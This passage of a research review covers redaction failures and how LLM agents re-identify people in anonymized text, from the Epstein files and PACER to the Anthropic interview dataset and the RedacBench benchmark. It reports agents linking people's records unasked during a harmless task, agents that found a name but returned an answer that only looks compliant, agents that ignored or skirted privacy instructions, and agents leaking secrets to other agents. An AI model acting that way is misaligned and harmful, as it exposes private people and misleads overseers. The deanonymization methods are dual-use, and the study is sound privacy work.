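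Duplicates are a particular problem in a large release. Staff must make a redaction in every copy of a file, because readers can otherwise fill in the gap from another version. Measuring recall one document at a time would not show this problem. DW's *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, found the same problem in sound recordings. One version of a call to a tip line had the caller's phone number bleeped out, but another included the number and the caller's full name.

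The department also removed too much. It blacked out "Joseph" in a caption about a Nativity scene and, apparently, the name of a dog in an email about bathing it, according to the Associated Press review in Newsday (2026). Clinical software makes the same kind of error when it mistakes drug names for surnames. More seriously, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee faulted the department in a November 2026 report for concealing the names of alleged co-conspirators, as well as for exposing victims (Newsday, *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records*, 2026). The committee presumed that the department missed names it should have redacted because it reviewed the records quickly.

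Correcting the files has been slow. The US attorney for the Southern District of New York told the court that staff would take down documents when victims flagged them and repost a redacted version, "ideally within 24 to 36 hours", according to PBS's *Government says its fixing thousands of documents in Epstein related files*. Six months after the release, DW still found dozens of files with names, faces or email addresses that could identify victims, witnesses or informants. In one transcript, the department had redacted a survivor's name everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name.

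Taking a file down also does not remove the copies people have already saved. DW obtained an early copy of the release from a public archive and found that more than 500,000 of its files were missing from the department's website by mid-February. Anyone who had saved the archived copy still had those files, though not all of them necessarily contained errors, because the department was adding, removing and replacing files throughout.

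### Earlier cases and how common they are

In 2009, the US Transportation Security Administration posted an airport screening manual online with sensitive passages covered by black boxes but not deleted. In 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, who had chaired Trump's 2016 campaign, made the same mistake in a court filing, revealing to reporters that prosecutors had accused him of lying about sharing polling data with an associate. The airport manual is the closer parallel to redacting an AI answer because it described security procedures and not just people.

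*Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (Freedom to Tinker, 2011) reports how often redactions failed in a sample of filings from PACER, the federal courts' online records system. Timothy B. Lee, the researcher who did the count, could find no earlier systematic study. His software searched 1.8 million documents and found black redaction boxes in about 2,000. It flagged a few hundred in which the boxes seemed to cover text, and Lee checked these by hand. The redaction had failed in 194 of them.

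That is about one in 9,300 of all the documents, but almost one in ten of those with boxes. The second figure is the relevant one for anyone relying on a black box. The failure rate would be lower for redacted documents in general, because Lee left out about 3,500 filings in which lawyers had replaced the text with rows of Xs, which does remove the words. If all of those redactions worked, the rate across both groups was about 3.5%.

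Around 130 of the 194 failures seemed to come from commercial lawsuits where companies were trying to hide trade secrets such as sales figures. Others exposed medical details, addresses, or the names of witnesses and jurors. Lee's software could not detect failures in scanned pages, so there may have been more. PACER reportedly held about 500 million documents at the time. At the same rate, it would have contained more than 50,000 failures, but Lee's documents were not a random sample. His own estimate was "probably tens of thousands".

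In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) later searched a larger version of the same archive, with over 10 million documents, and found 6,541 names still readable under redactions in 710 court documents, or about one document in 14,000. This rate is slightly lower than Lee's, but the two aren't comparable because Lee counted any exposed text, while Bland and colleagues counted only documents that exposed a name. The larger archive also probably included many of the filings that Lee had examined.

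They found no such failures in three collections of government documents: files released under the Freedom of Information Act, reports by inspectors general, and records in the Digital National Security Archive. They attribute this to more robust procedures. An agency can set up one process and check it, whereas court filings come from thousands of law firms, each with its own software and habits.

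Some of the failures come from bad software. Bland and colleagues tested 11 popular redaction tools and found that two left the full text in the file, though one of these had an extra step that removed it. A lawyer using such a tool would see a black box and have no reason to suspect that the text was still there. Leaving text under a box is also the easiest failure to prevent. Lee urged the courts to scan every new filing automatically, and the non-profit Free Law Project now offers free software for this, called *X-Ray*, which can process millions of PDFs. It detects rectangles drawn over text, which the organisation calls the most common type of bad redaction.

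### What the page layout gives away

None of this software would help with the other leak that Bland and colleagues studied, which remains even after a tool deletes the text. The other nine tools they tested did delete it, but they normally kept the rest of the page in place, so the gap was as wide as the missing words. In most fonts an "m" is wider than an "i", so the width of the gap rules out many names. Some word processors also adjust the spacing by amounts too small to see, depending on the letters in the line. These adjustments can survive in the text around the gap and rule out still more names.

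In 2011, Lee found that the redaction tool in Adobe Acrobat worked correctly, but Lee checked only whether the words were gone. Bland and colleagues later found that the tool left information about the width of the deleted text.

Bland and colleagues measured the leak by simulating deletions in newspaper text and counting how many names on a list fitted each gap. They express the result in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. When common surnames are weighted by their frequency on US voter rolls, guessing one without any clue is as hard as picking from about 8,800 equally likely names (13.1 bits). In text in Times New Roman, the width of the gap reveals 7.8 bits. The spacing produced by older versions of Microsoft Word raises this to 10.8, which leaves the equivalent of about five names. The table shows how often the best guess would be right.

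| Deleted text and font | Width of gap only | Width and spacing (Word 2007–2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Surname, Times New Roman | 28% | 59% |
| Surname, Calibri | 66% | 81% |
| First name and surname, Times New Roman | 4% | 20% |
| First name and surname, Calibri | 16% | 38% |

These percentages apply to a reader who knows that the missing word is a surname, has a list that includes it, and understands how the software set the page. Real documents were much harder. The three government collections contained about 58,000 redactions, and Bland and colleagues tested the 778 that they were sure hid a name or similar word and that fitted their model of Word's spacing. Their program found no match for more than half of these. For the rest, it typically left several hundred possible names in the Freedom of Information files and about a thousand in the inspectors' reports. A single candidate remained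 in only eight cases, and even those could be wrong, because the true name might not have been in the program's dictionary.

The paper says it "effectively" reversed hundreds of redactions, which is too strong a claim when the result is a list of several hundred names. Elsewhere it more carefully describes the technique as a way of ruling out candidates. Still, a reader who knows the context often starts with a short list. Someone who suspects one of 8,000 employees needs only 13 bits of information to identify the right one. Five of the eight single matches came from nine redactions in the national security archive that all hid a nationality, and there are only a few hundred nationalities to choose from.

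The same reasoning applies to the December Epstein files. Wyatt noted that some of them use Courier, a typeface in which every letter has the same width, so a reader can count the missing letters. Knowing the length of a surname provides only 2.7 of the 13.1 bits needed to identify it, which leaves the equivalent of well over a thousand names. The letter count would help far more if the reader had already narrowed the choice to four or five people.

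Longer passages and numbers are much safer from this kind of leak. In a sample of 100 redactions, Bland and colleagues classed 26 as phrases too long to attack and 17 as numbers, which are not vulnerable because digits nearly always have the same width. Operational detail often consists of quantities and whole sentences, so the layout would usually reveal less about a method than about a name.

Turning the page into an image, as the Justice Department did, reduces the leak but does not remove it. It also took away much of the resolution of the department's photographs and left its PDFs without the internal labels that accessibility standards require. Bland and colleagues think the only completely secure method is probably the one the National Security Agency recommends, which is to replace the sensitive words in the original document with meaningless filler before making the PDF. Lee had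 recommended the same thing 12 years earlier. Replacing the text isn't always possible, because the person redacting may not have the original, and some legal rules restrict changes to a document's layout. An AI provider has neither problem, since it controls the answer before anyone sees it and can replace whatever it removes with a marker of fixed length.

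## Anonymized interviews: how AI agents identify speakers after names are removed

Long before language models, researchers knew that a few ordinary facts can single a person out. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of people in the United States were probably the only ones with their combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, put the figure at 63% using the 2000 census. Hospital records released without names often contained these three facts, and so did the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which Sweeney bought for $20. The list covered five ZIP codes, two sexes and about 36,500 possible birth dates, or about 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters, so most voters would have one to themselves. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008),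 in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that other kinds of facts can also single people out. Netflix had published the film ratings of about 480,000 subscribers without their names. Eight of a subscriber's ratings, with dates known to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. For 68%, two ratings with more exact dates were enough.

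A few facts that identify nobody on their own can together identify a person, as Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (2019). For a long time, exploiting this took a purpose-built algorithm and a lot of manual checking. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the Netflix task to AI agents, which are language models that can run code or use tools such as a web browser. The agents had only general instructions in plain English. Given two imprecise ratings and 1,000 subscribers to choose from, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the older method and 53% for a Claude 4.5 model. With eight ratings, both agents and the older method scored at least 97%.

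### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic announced an AI interviewer that it had tested on 1,250 professionals. It published all the transcripts, in which 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs talk about how they use AI at work. In the scientists' interviews, Anthropic removed names, advisers and publication titles but kept the descriptions of the research.

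In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) studied the interviews with scientists, whom the AI interviewer had asked to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output. A language model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned a published work. An agent with web search then looked for each work and rated its confidence in every candidate. It matched seven interviews to publications with very high confidence, and Li accepted six of these matches after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

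Finding the work does not always identify the speaker. Some of the six works were theses with a single author, who must be the speaker, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on interview transcripts from 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of them and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers rejected two names because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile, and counted the other nine as correct. Ko and colleagues separately confirmed six matches among the scientists. Neither paper reveals who the matched scientists are, so it is unclear whether these are the same six as Li's.

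Two later papers, both coauthored by Li, covered all 1,250 interviews. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) kept 53 interviews for which they had evidence pointing to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Wen and Li (2026) used a stricter test in *AGENTDOXX*. On their first pass, a model proposed a confident match for 124 interviews, but 60 of these matches were to the dataset itself and three were to a business. Wen and Li then repeated the search up to four times for each interview that led to an individual, and accepted a match only if the same person came up at least three times, which left 43 interviews.

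| Study | Interviews searched | Matches | Share of those searched | Share of the full group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | 25% | 4.8% of 125 scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% | 7.2% of 125 scientists |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% | 4.2% of 1,250 |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% of 1,250 |

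Most of the gap between 27% and 3.4% comes from the choice of interviews. Li and Lermen et al. each searched only interviews that seemed likely to lead to a publication, and their rates fall to 5% and 7% when counted against all 125 scientists. The full set is mostly workforce interviews, which probably rarely describe published work, and Wen and Li did confirm matches for a higher share of scientists than of other participants. The studies also used different agents and different rules for what counted as a match.

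Nobody outside Anthropic can check these figures, because the dataset does not include the participants' identities. Repeating a search filters out lucky guesses, but an agent that names the same wrong person every time would pass Wen and Li's test. Their method could also miss people, because they rarely searched again when the first pass produced no confident match. Li expects the number of identifiable participants to grow as more of the projects they described are published. The match that Li rejected probably involved one of these unpublished projects. It seemed to be still under review, but the agent had already found similar papers by an overlapping group of authors.

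Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, it had clarified the dataset's description but taken no further action. But the AI interviewer had assured people in the workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some of the scientists had implicitly criticized their colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules.

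### Synthetic interviews with known speakers

To measure how often agents succeed, researchers need texts whose authors they know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers. From the remaining text, an agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. These users had made their identities public, so the rate would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous.

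Wen and Li built a similar test for interviews, called AgentDoxx. They started with 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum, and had linked to web pages about themselves or their work. A language model collected facts about each person from those pages. Another model wrote an interview in which the person talks about using AI at work, with eight questions modelled on Anthropic's. Wen and Li told this model to hint at direct identifiers instead of stating them. Two more models checked the interviews for direct identifiers, and human reviewers read everything they flagged and removed any identifiers that remained.

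The interviews state 31% of the collected facts outright and convey another 22% indirectly. They also seem realistic. When 30 people tried to tell them apart from Anthropic's real interviews, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Wen and Li then asked 15 configurations to identify the speakers. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as how much it reasons before answering and whether it can search the web. They hid any r/IAmA pages that appeared in search results. The best five configurations each identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the speakers. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards.

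Web search accounts for only part of this success. Without it, three open-weight models identified 15–28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. With search, the main difficulty was finding a page about the right person. Once the speaker's name appeared in the search results, the agents identified the speaker correctly 91% of the time, but even the best configuration's searches returned the name in only 53% of interviews.

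The agents' confidence ratings also helped distinguish correct names from wrong ones. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18–45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89–97% of those rated high or very high confidence. Someone who ran such an agent on thousands of interviews could therefore discard most of the wrong answers without checking any. Wrong answers can also do harm, because they attribute an interview to someone who never gave it.

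The 48% does not represent the risk to an average interviewee. Everyone in the test has a public web page, many are journalists, filmmakers or company founders, and the facts in the interviews came from pages that a search engine can find. The models may also have been trained on their Reddit posts, and hiding r/IAmA from the search results would not prevent a model from using what it learned from them. Anthropic's participants are probably closer to typical, and their confirmed rate was 3.4%. But that test used a smaller model and a strict rule for accepting matches, so a stronger agent might well identify more people.

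### What masking leaves behind

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of the synthetic interviews, using 12 of the configurations. They chose only interviews that at least one configuration had already identified, so accuracy is much higher than on the full set, and the figures are mainly useful for comparing the defences.

| Change to the interview | Mean accuracy | Accuracy of the best configuration | Characters changed |
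|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% | 0% |
| Named-entity masking | 62.0% | 85.3% | 0.42% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% | 1.50% |
| Paraphrasing the identifying phrases | 48.4% | 72.7% | 0.91% |
| Removing the identifying phrases | 35.1% | 55.9% | 2.64% |
| Inserting false details | 34.2% | 56.6% | 0.85% |

Named-entity masking, the usual practice when researchers release large collections of text, protected speakers the least. Wen and Li report that in 85.3% of the masked interviews, at least one of the 12 configurations still identified the speaker. Kimi K3 alone identified 85.3%, so the combined figure must be higher unless the other 11 configurations identified no one that Kimi K3 missed.

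The masking tool was Presidio, which also had the lowest recall of the four tools tested on clinical notes. A better tool would probably not have helped much here, because reviewers had already removed the names and there was little left to mask. The same was true of Anthropic's real interviews. After Li and colleagues ran Presidio on the 53 they considered identifiable, three agents still identified 26, 27 and 40 of the speakers. The agents' failure to identify the rest may be partly due to chance, since an agent that identifies someone once will not always do so again.

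Masking fails because the ordinary phrases left in the text can still identify the speaker. A speaker's role, a description of a project and the years it took can together fit only one person, even when no name appears. The interviews that Li matched to publications agreed with them on methods, results, timelines and team composition. In several cases, participants gave the details that made a project recognisable in answer to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions.

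Ko and colleagues saw a similar pattern. A description of methods narrowed the search to a small research field, and the speaker's role and the project's timing then ruled out others working on the same topic. In one case, a scientist had described their research philosophy in nearly the same words as on a public profile.

People also become easier to identify as they reveal more details. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments in one Reddit film community with their comments in others, using only the films they discussed. They set the system's confidence threshold so that 90% of its matches would be correct. The system matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

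Agents can also identify people from ordinary chatbot conversations. Ko and colleagues masked the names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations, then gave an agent all the conversations at once. The agent correctly named one person by combining their location, employer, research topic and the timing of career events. For most of the other conversations, it only narrowed the search to a broad group.

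How much a description reveals depends on what public information exists about people in that profession. In AgentDoxx, the configurations confidently and correctly identified an average of 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are easy to search and together usually fit one person, whereas an actor shares each film with a large cast.

Removing identifying passages worked much better than masking names. A language model went through records of the agents' searches and reasoning and marked the passages that had helped to identify each speaker. Wen and Li used these examples to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to find similar passages in 143 test interviews held out from its training. Deleting those passages lowered the agents' mean accuracy at identifying speakers to 35.1%, while paraphrasing them lowered it only to 48.4%.

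Deletion removed about six times as much text as masking did, so some of the improvement may come from removing more text. Wen and Li also trained the small model on attacks by the same agents they then used to test it. An agent that relies on other clues might identify more speakers.

Having a language model replace true facts about the speaker with plausible false ones of the same type was about as effective as deletion and changed less text. None of the 12 configurations identified the speaker in 44 of the 143 interviews, but at least one did in the other 99 (69%). Some agents noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors, and relied on the remaining true facts. False details also make an interview less useful for research, because readers cannot tell which statements are true.

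The averages understate the remaining risk because they include several weak models and one with no web search. A determined attacker would use the strongest agent available, and the best configuration still identified more than half of the speakers after either defence.

Li and colleagues measured how useful the 53 real interviews remained after editing by checking how often a reader could still connect facts about a speaker's background with what the speaker said about AI. Wen and Li did not measure usefulness. Presidio preserved 96% of these connections. A method that looked for the clues specific to each speaker and then rewrote those passages preserved 72–76%, and it cut the number of people identified to between 0 and 7, depending on the model and the attacker.

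### Telling the model not to identify anyone

A provider can also leave the text unedited and instruct the model not to identify people. Wen and Li added such an instruction to the system prompt, the directions a model receives before the user's request, and ran the same 12 configurations on the 143 unedited interviews. Mean accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, lower than any change to the text achieved. But the effect varied widely between models, as these five configurations show.

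| Configuration | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with the instruction | Name still appeared in search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning setting | 95.1% | 0.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

Llama 4 Maverick mostly did not follow the instruction and named someone, correctly or not, in 139 of the 143 interviews. Across all 12 configurations, the models named a person in 727 of 1,716 answers and gave no name in the other 989.

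In 58% of the 989 answers that withheld the name, the model still described the speaker in detail, for example by giving the person's occupation, employer and research area. In one, the model said it was withholding the identity and then described a research fellow in biochemical engineering at two named institutions. The other 42% of answers were empty.

These answers resemble the partial answers that providers give to dual-use questions. Wen and Li point out that a description like the research fellow's is in effect a search query for the missing name. They did not test how many names a reader could recover this way, so the 58% is the share of withheld answers that contained a description, not the share that revealed who the person was. A description also helps only if it adds something to the interview, which the user already has. The names of the two institutions probably did, because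 Wen and Li had told the model that wrote the interviews to leave such names out.

In 37% of the 989 answers, the agent had already retrieved the speaker's name during its search. One agent made eight searches, two of which included the speaker's real name, and received eight pages that named the person, but then returned an empty answer. Anyone who read only that answer would think the instruction had worked.

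A name left in the search results does no harm if the user cannot see the results. Whether the user can see them depends on the software around the model. A person running an open-weight model on their own computer can read everything and can also delete the instruction. Wen and Li therefore recommend checking what an agent retrieves as well as its final answer.

Agents may also identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small invented tables with exactly one person in common, who was identified by a name or customer number in only one table. The user asked only for a harmless analysis, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. The Claude 4.5 model linked the person's two records in 77% of cases on average, and GPT-5 in 13%. Each table had only ten records, so the match was easier to find than it would be in real data.

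A privacy instruction reduced these rates to 7% and 0%. It also made the agents somewhat worse at the harmless task. The Claude model's completion rate fell from 97% to 92%, and GPT-5's fell from 87% to 77%.

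## Language models as redactors: removing facts and not only names

In the interview tests, the only secret to protect was the speaker's identity. Companies and governments also need to hide other kinds of facts, such as the terms of a deal or a plan to close a site. A tool that masks names and numbers can leave such a fact intact, because no single word reveals it. A language model can instead read a written policy, look for passages that violate it, and reword them. *RedacBench* measures how well language models do this.

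### Scoring facts instead of words

The benchmark contains 514 texts: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and 36 student essays. It pairs them with 187 security policies, which range from narrow (keep instructors' names confidential) to broad (keep strategic business plans confidential). A language model split the texts into 8,053 propositions, each a minimal unit of information that a reader can infer, and two annotators corrected them. Some propositions are facts that a text only implies, such as a writer's connection to a company whose meeting they attended.

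Each proposition is either sensitive under the policies or permitted. After a redactor has edited a text, another language model judges whether each proposition can still be inferred from what remains. This gives two scores:

security = sensitive propositions removed / all sensitive propositions

utility = permitted propositions preserved / all permitted propositions

Security is therefore a form of recall. Suppose a policy makes plans to close sites confidential, and an email reads: "The Leeds warehouse closes in June and the staff will lose their jobs. Dana, please book a room for eight on Tuesday and order lunch." The email contains four sensitive facts (a warehouse is closing, it is in Leeds, it closes in June, and its staff will lose their jobs) and four permitted ones (Dana should book a room, it is for eight people, it is for Tuesday, and she should order lunch).

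| Redacted version | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| "The [redacted] warehouse closes in [redacted] and the staff will lose their jobs. Dana, please book a room for eight on Tuesday and order lunch." | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |
| "There will be some changes. Dana, please book a room." | 4/4 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |

The first version hides the place and date but still reveals the closure. The second hides the closure but is much less useful to Dana.

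### What masking and rewriting removed

*RedacBench* tested 11 language models with two redaction methods. In masking, the model replaces sensitive words with a marker. The other method adapts adversarial anonymization, which *GRASP* (2026) describes as two models taking turns, with one inferring the private facts a text still exposes and the other editing the text to remove them. In the *RedacBench* version, a model lists everything in the text that violates the policy, then replaces those details with general descriptions, such as "the employee" for a name. A second pass repeats both steps on the rewritten text.

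The table gives the scores of five of the models, in percent, for masking and for one and two rewriting passes.

| Model | Security, masking | Security, one pass | Security, two passes | Utility, masking | Utility, one pass | Utility, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 63.4 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
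| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2 | 53.7 | 60.2 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 59.1 | 44.4 |

Masking removed between 36% and 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model. More capable models were no better at masking, and GPT-5 removed fewer facts than Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. Rewriting removed more. The highest security score, 80.9%, came from two passes by GPT-5-mini, which still left about one sensitive fact in five and kept only 37.6% of the permitted content. If each text had five sensitive facts and the misses were independent, about two thirds of the texts would still reveal at least one.

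Rewriting can also add false information. In GPT-4.1's rewritten texts, 3.4% of the propositions had no support in the original. That share is small, but the additions are unmarked in smoothly rewritten text, so readers have no warning of them.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. To estimate how much models could improve, the team redacted the texts by hand in three versions. The version most cautious about removing permitted content scored 62.8% for security and 85.2% for utility. GPT-5-mini had almost the same security after one pass but kept only 57.2% of the permitted content, so it could have kept much of what it removed.

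Even with manual redaction, removing more facts lowered utility by about three points for each extra point of security. The other two manual versions scored 69.8% and 72.6% for security, with utility of 66.0% and 57.5%. Presumably the easily separable facts had already been removed, and the remaining sensitive facts were mixed up with permitted ones. None of the manual versions reached GPT-5-mini's security score of 80.9%.

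### Why repeated passes cost utility

Each further pass checks for sensitive details that earlier passes missed, so security tends to rise. But the model receives only the text left by the previous pass, so it cannot restore permitted facts that were already removed, and it may misclassify more of them as violations. Sensitive and permitted facts also share sentences, and making a sentence vague enough to hide one fact often hides the other.

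With GPT-4.1-mini, security rose from 53.7% after one pass to 75.2% after three, while utility fell from 68.3% to 47.0%, a loss of about one point of utility for each point of security gained. After seven passes, this model did slightly better than GPT-5 did after two, so a provider can partly make up for a weaker model by running more passes.

A second pass did not improve security for GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest OpenAI model in the test. Its security fell from 64.1% to 61.7%, and its utility rose from 52.6% to 54.6%. Because a second pass is unlikely to restore facts that the first one removed, part of this change is probably noise, and differences of two percentage points between models may be noise too.

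### How far the scores depend on the judge

In these tests, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each proposition could still be inferred from the text. To check its accuracy, the team gave it the original texts, and it failed to recognise 1.45% of the propositions. When they removed the evidence for each proposition, it wrongly judged 2.62% to be still inferable. Both error rates are small compared with the differences between masking and rewriting.

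However, these were clear cases, in which the evidence was either all there or gone. Redaction often leaves something in between, such as "a colleague's absence" where the original named the colleague and gave the reason. Here judges disagree widely. The team had several models score the same texts, all redacted by GPT-4.1 (each cell gives security and then utility, in percent):

| Judge | Masking | Two rewriting passes |
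|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 / 36.8 | 96.6 / 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.2 / 41.5 | 91.5 / 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.4 / 82.0 | 77.0 / 44.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 31.8 / 86.4 | 48.8 / 77.6 |

The measured share of sensitive facts that masking removed rose from 36% to 87% when GPT-5 was the judge. More capable judges counted fewer facts as inferable, which makes a redaction look safer and less useful, so the percentages depend on the judge. All the judges ranked the methods in the same order, though, so the finding that rewriting removes more and preserves less is fairly secure.

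A high security score from a strict judge is not very reassuring, because the judge was told to rely only on the text, while a real reader may also guess or use outside knowledge.

People also disagree about which information is sensitive. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, asked 85 people to redact excerpts from documents such as emails, legal papers and medical records. On average, the participants hid 89.4% of the items labelled in the benchmark as always needing redaction, such as passwords, but only 47.7% of the items whose sensitivity depends on context. Some people hid nearly all of the context-dependent items and others almost none, so there was no single human standard to compare a model with.

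On the same excerpts, leading models scored an average of 0.81 out of 1, and the participants' majority choice scored 0.77. The score rewards covering the items that must be removed and penalises unnecessary or imprecise redactions. On the full set of 200 documents, the models' average fell to 0.71. A written policy, as in *RedacBench*, settles some of the disagreement, but someone still has to decide which facts violate it.

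### What a reader with background knowledge can fill in

*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) measured how much outside knowledge helps a reader recover masked text. The study used three sets of English texts with personal details masked: 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and 298 synthetic clinical notes. A language model tried to fill in each masked passage using different amounts of background material. The table shows how often a small model restored the exact words.

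| Background material | Biographies | Court rulings | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| General material | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Also the originals of other documents in the set | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| Also the original of the document itself | 80% | 66% | 91% |

Their headline result, that a reader can recover as many as 80% of masked passages, comes from the last row, where the reader already has the unredacted document. This can happen in practice, as when some names that the Justice Department had redacted in the Epstein files were readable in another copy of the same file. But the result is weak evidence about a text whose original is not available anywhere.

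The middle rows are closer to an ordinary attacker's position, and their rates are mostly low, except for the 42% for clinical notes. The notes cover only 85 invented patients, so another note about the same patient often contains the missing detail. "General material" varied between the sets. For the court rulings, it included made-up news articles and blog posts about the same cases, which would make the gaps easier to fill. For the clinical notes, it included the patients' own records in a structured data format. This hardly helped, perhaps because the model could not navigate that format, though a better model probably could.

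Requiring an exact match is also a demanding test. In the court rulings, a larger model, Mistral-Nemo, restored the exact wording slightly more often without background material, but no more often with it. However, it often produced a variant of the right answer. When partial matches earned credit, it scored 25% with no background material and about 48% with either of the two middle levels of background.

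Names and other direct identifiers were harder to restore than indirect details such as dates and places. Given the originals of other rulings, the small model restored 0.8% of the direct identifiers in a ruling and 15.4% of the indirect ones. Charpentier and Lison conclude that a reader with modest background knowledge can recover most indirect details, but their figures support this only when the original of the redacted ruling is available.

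Filling in the gaps without the original ruling also did little to reveal whom the ruling was about. A separate model ranked all 127 possible people and placed the right one in its top ten for 28% of the masked rulings, compared with 8% by chance. After the small model filled in the gaps, this rose to between 29% and 32% without the original ruling, and to 61% with it.

These rates could be too low or too high for present purposes. The models were small (335 million and 12 billion parameters), and current ones contain far more knowledge. But the biographies and rulings are public, so the models may have been trained on the originals.

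Reconstruction can also be useful to the redactor. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) studied methods that swap words one at a time for randomly chosen alternatives. They found that language models could infer some of the original meaning from the clues left behind, which they call "contextual vulnerability". In some settings, though, the model's reconstruction protected privacy better than the scrambled text it started from, so they suggest using reconstruction as a final step before release.

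### Text that arrives in pieces

A hospital or court can read a whole document before redacting it. Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a redactor may have to decide whether to redact a sentence before the model has written the next one. A sentence can look harmless until a later one explains it. In an email, "We fly to Oslo on Monday" reveals little unless the sender later says that the company is buying a Norwegian rival.

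*RedacBench* had GPT-4.1-nano redact each text in short pieces, and the model could see earlier pieces but not later ones. The model's security score was 55.2%, compared with 64.1% when it saw the whole text. The paper attributes the drop to the missing later context.

Utility rose at the same time, from 52.6% to 60.9%. Security fell by about one point for each point of utility gained. GPT-4.1-mini showed a similar trade-off in the opposite direction over repeated passes, gaining security and losing utility. The result could therefore also mean that the model redacted less readily when it was given short pieces. The experiment used only one small model and cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, more sensitive facts got through, and a provider cannot take back text that the user has already read.

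Providers can delay the text to reduce this risk. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings. The default scans one or more pieces of the answer before releasing them. The faster setting sends each piece immediately and scans in the background, so the user may see inappropriate content before the filter blocks the rest, and it does not support masking sensitive information. Even the default checks a limited stretch of text at a time, so it could still release a sentence that much later text makes revealing. Holding back the entire answer would solve this, but users would have to wait.

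Researchers have trained filters for unfinished answers. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents one that checks each new word or word fragment as the model produces it and can stop the answer midway. The filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates how harmful the likely continuations are before the text becomes harmful. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81.9 for streamed answers and 88.2 for users' complete prompts. The scores come from different tests, so the gap is only a rough sign that partial text is harder to classify. Both filters classify whether an answer is harmful overall, and neither removes a single fact while letting the rest continue, as redaction requires.

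### Messages between AI agents

The redactors described so far apply the same rules no matter who reads the text. When several AI agents share a task, one may be entitled to information that another is not. For example, a billing agent may need a patient's insurance number, while a booking agent does not. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) studied messages between such agents in 485 invented business, financial, medical and legal scenarios.

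Information reached the wrong agent even without an attacker. Adding agents to a two-agent system hardly changed the share of scenarios with some unauthorized disclosure, which stayed between 61% and 63%. But in up to 52% of scenarios, protected information reached one of the added agents.

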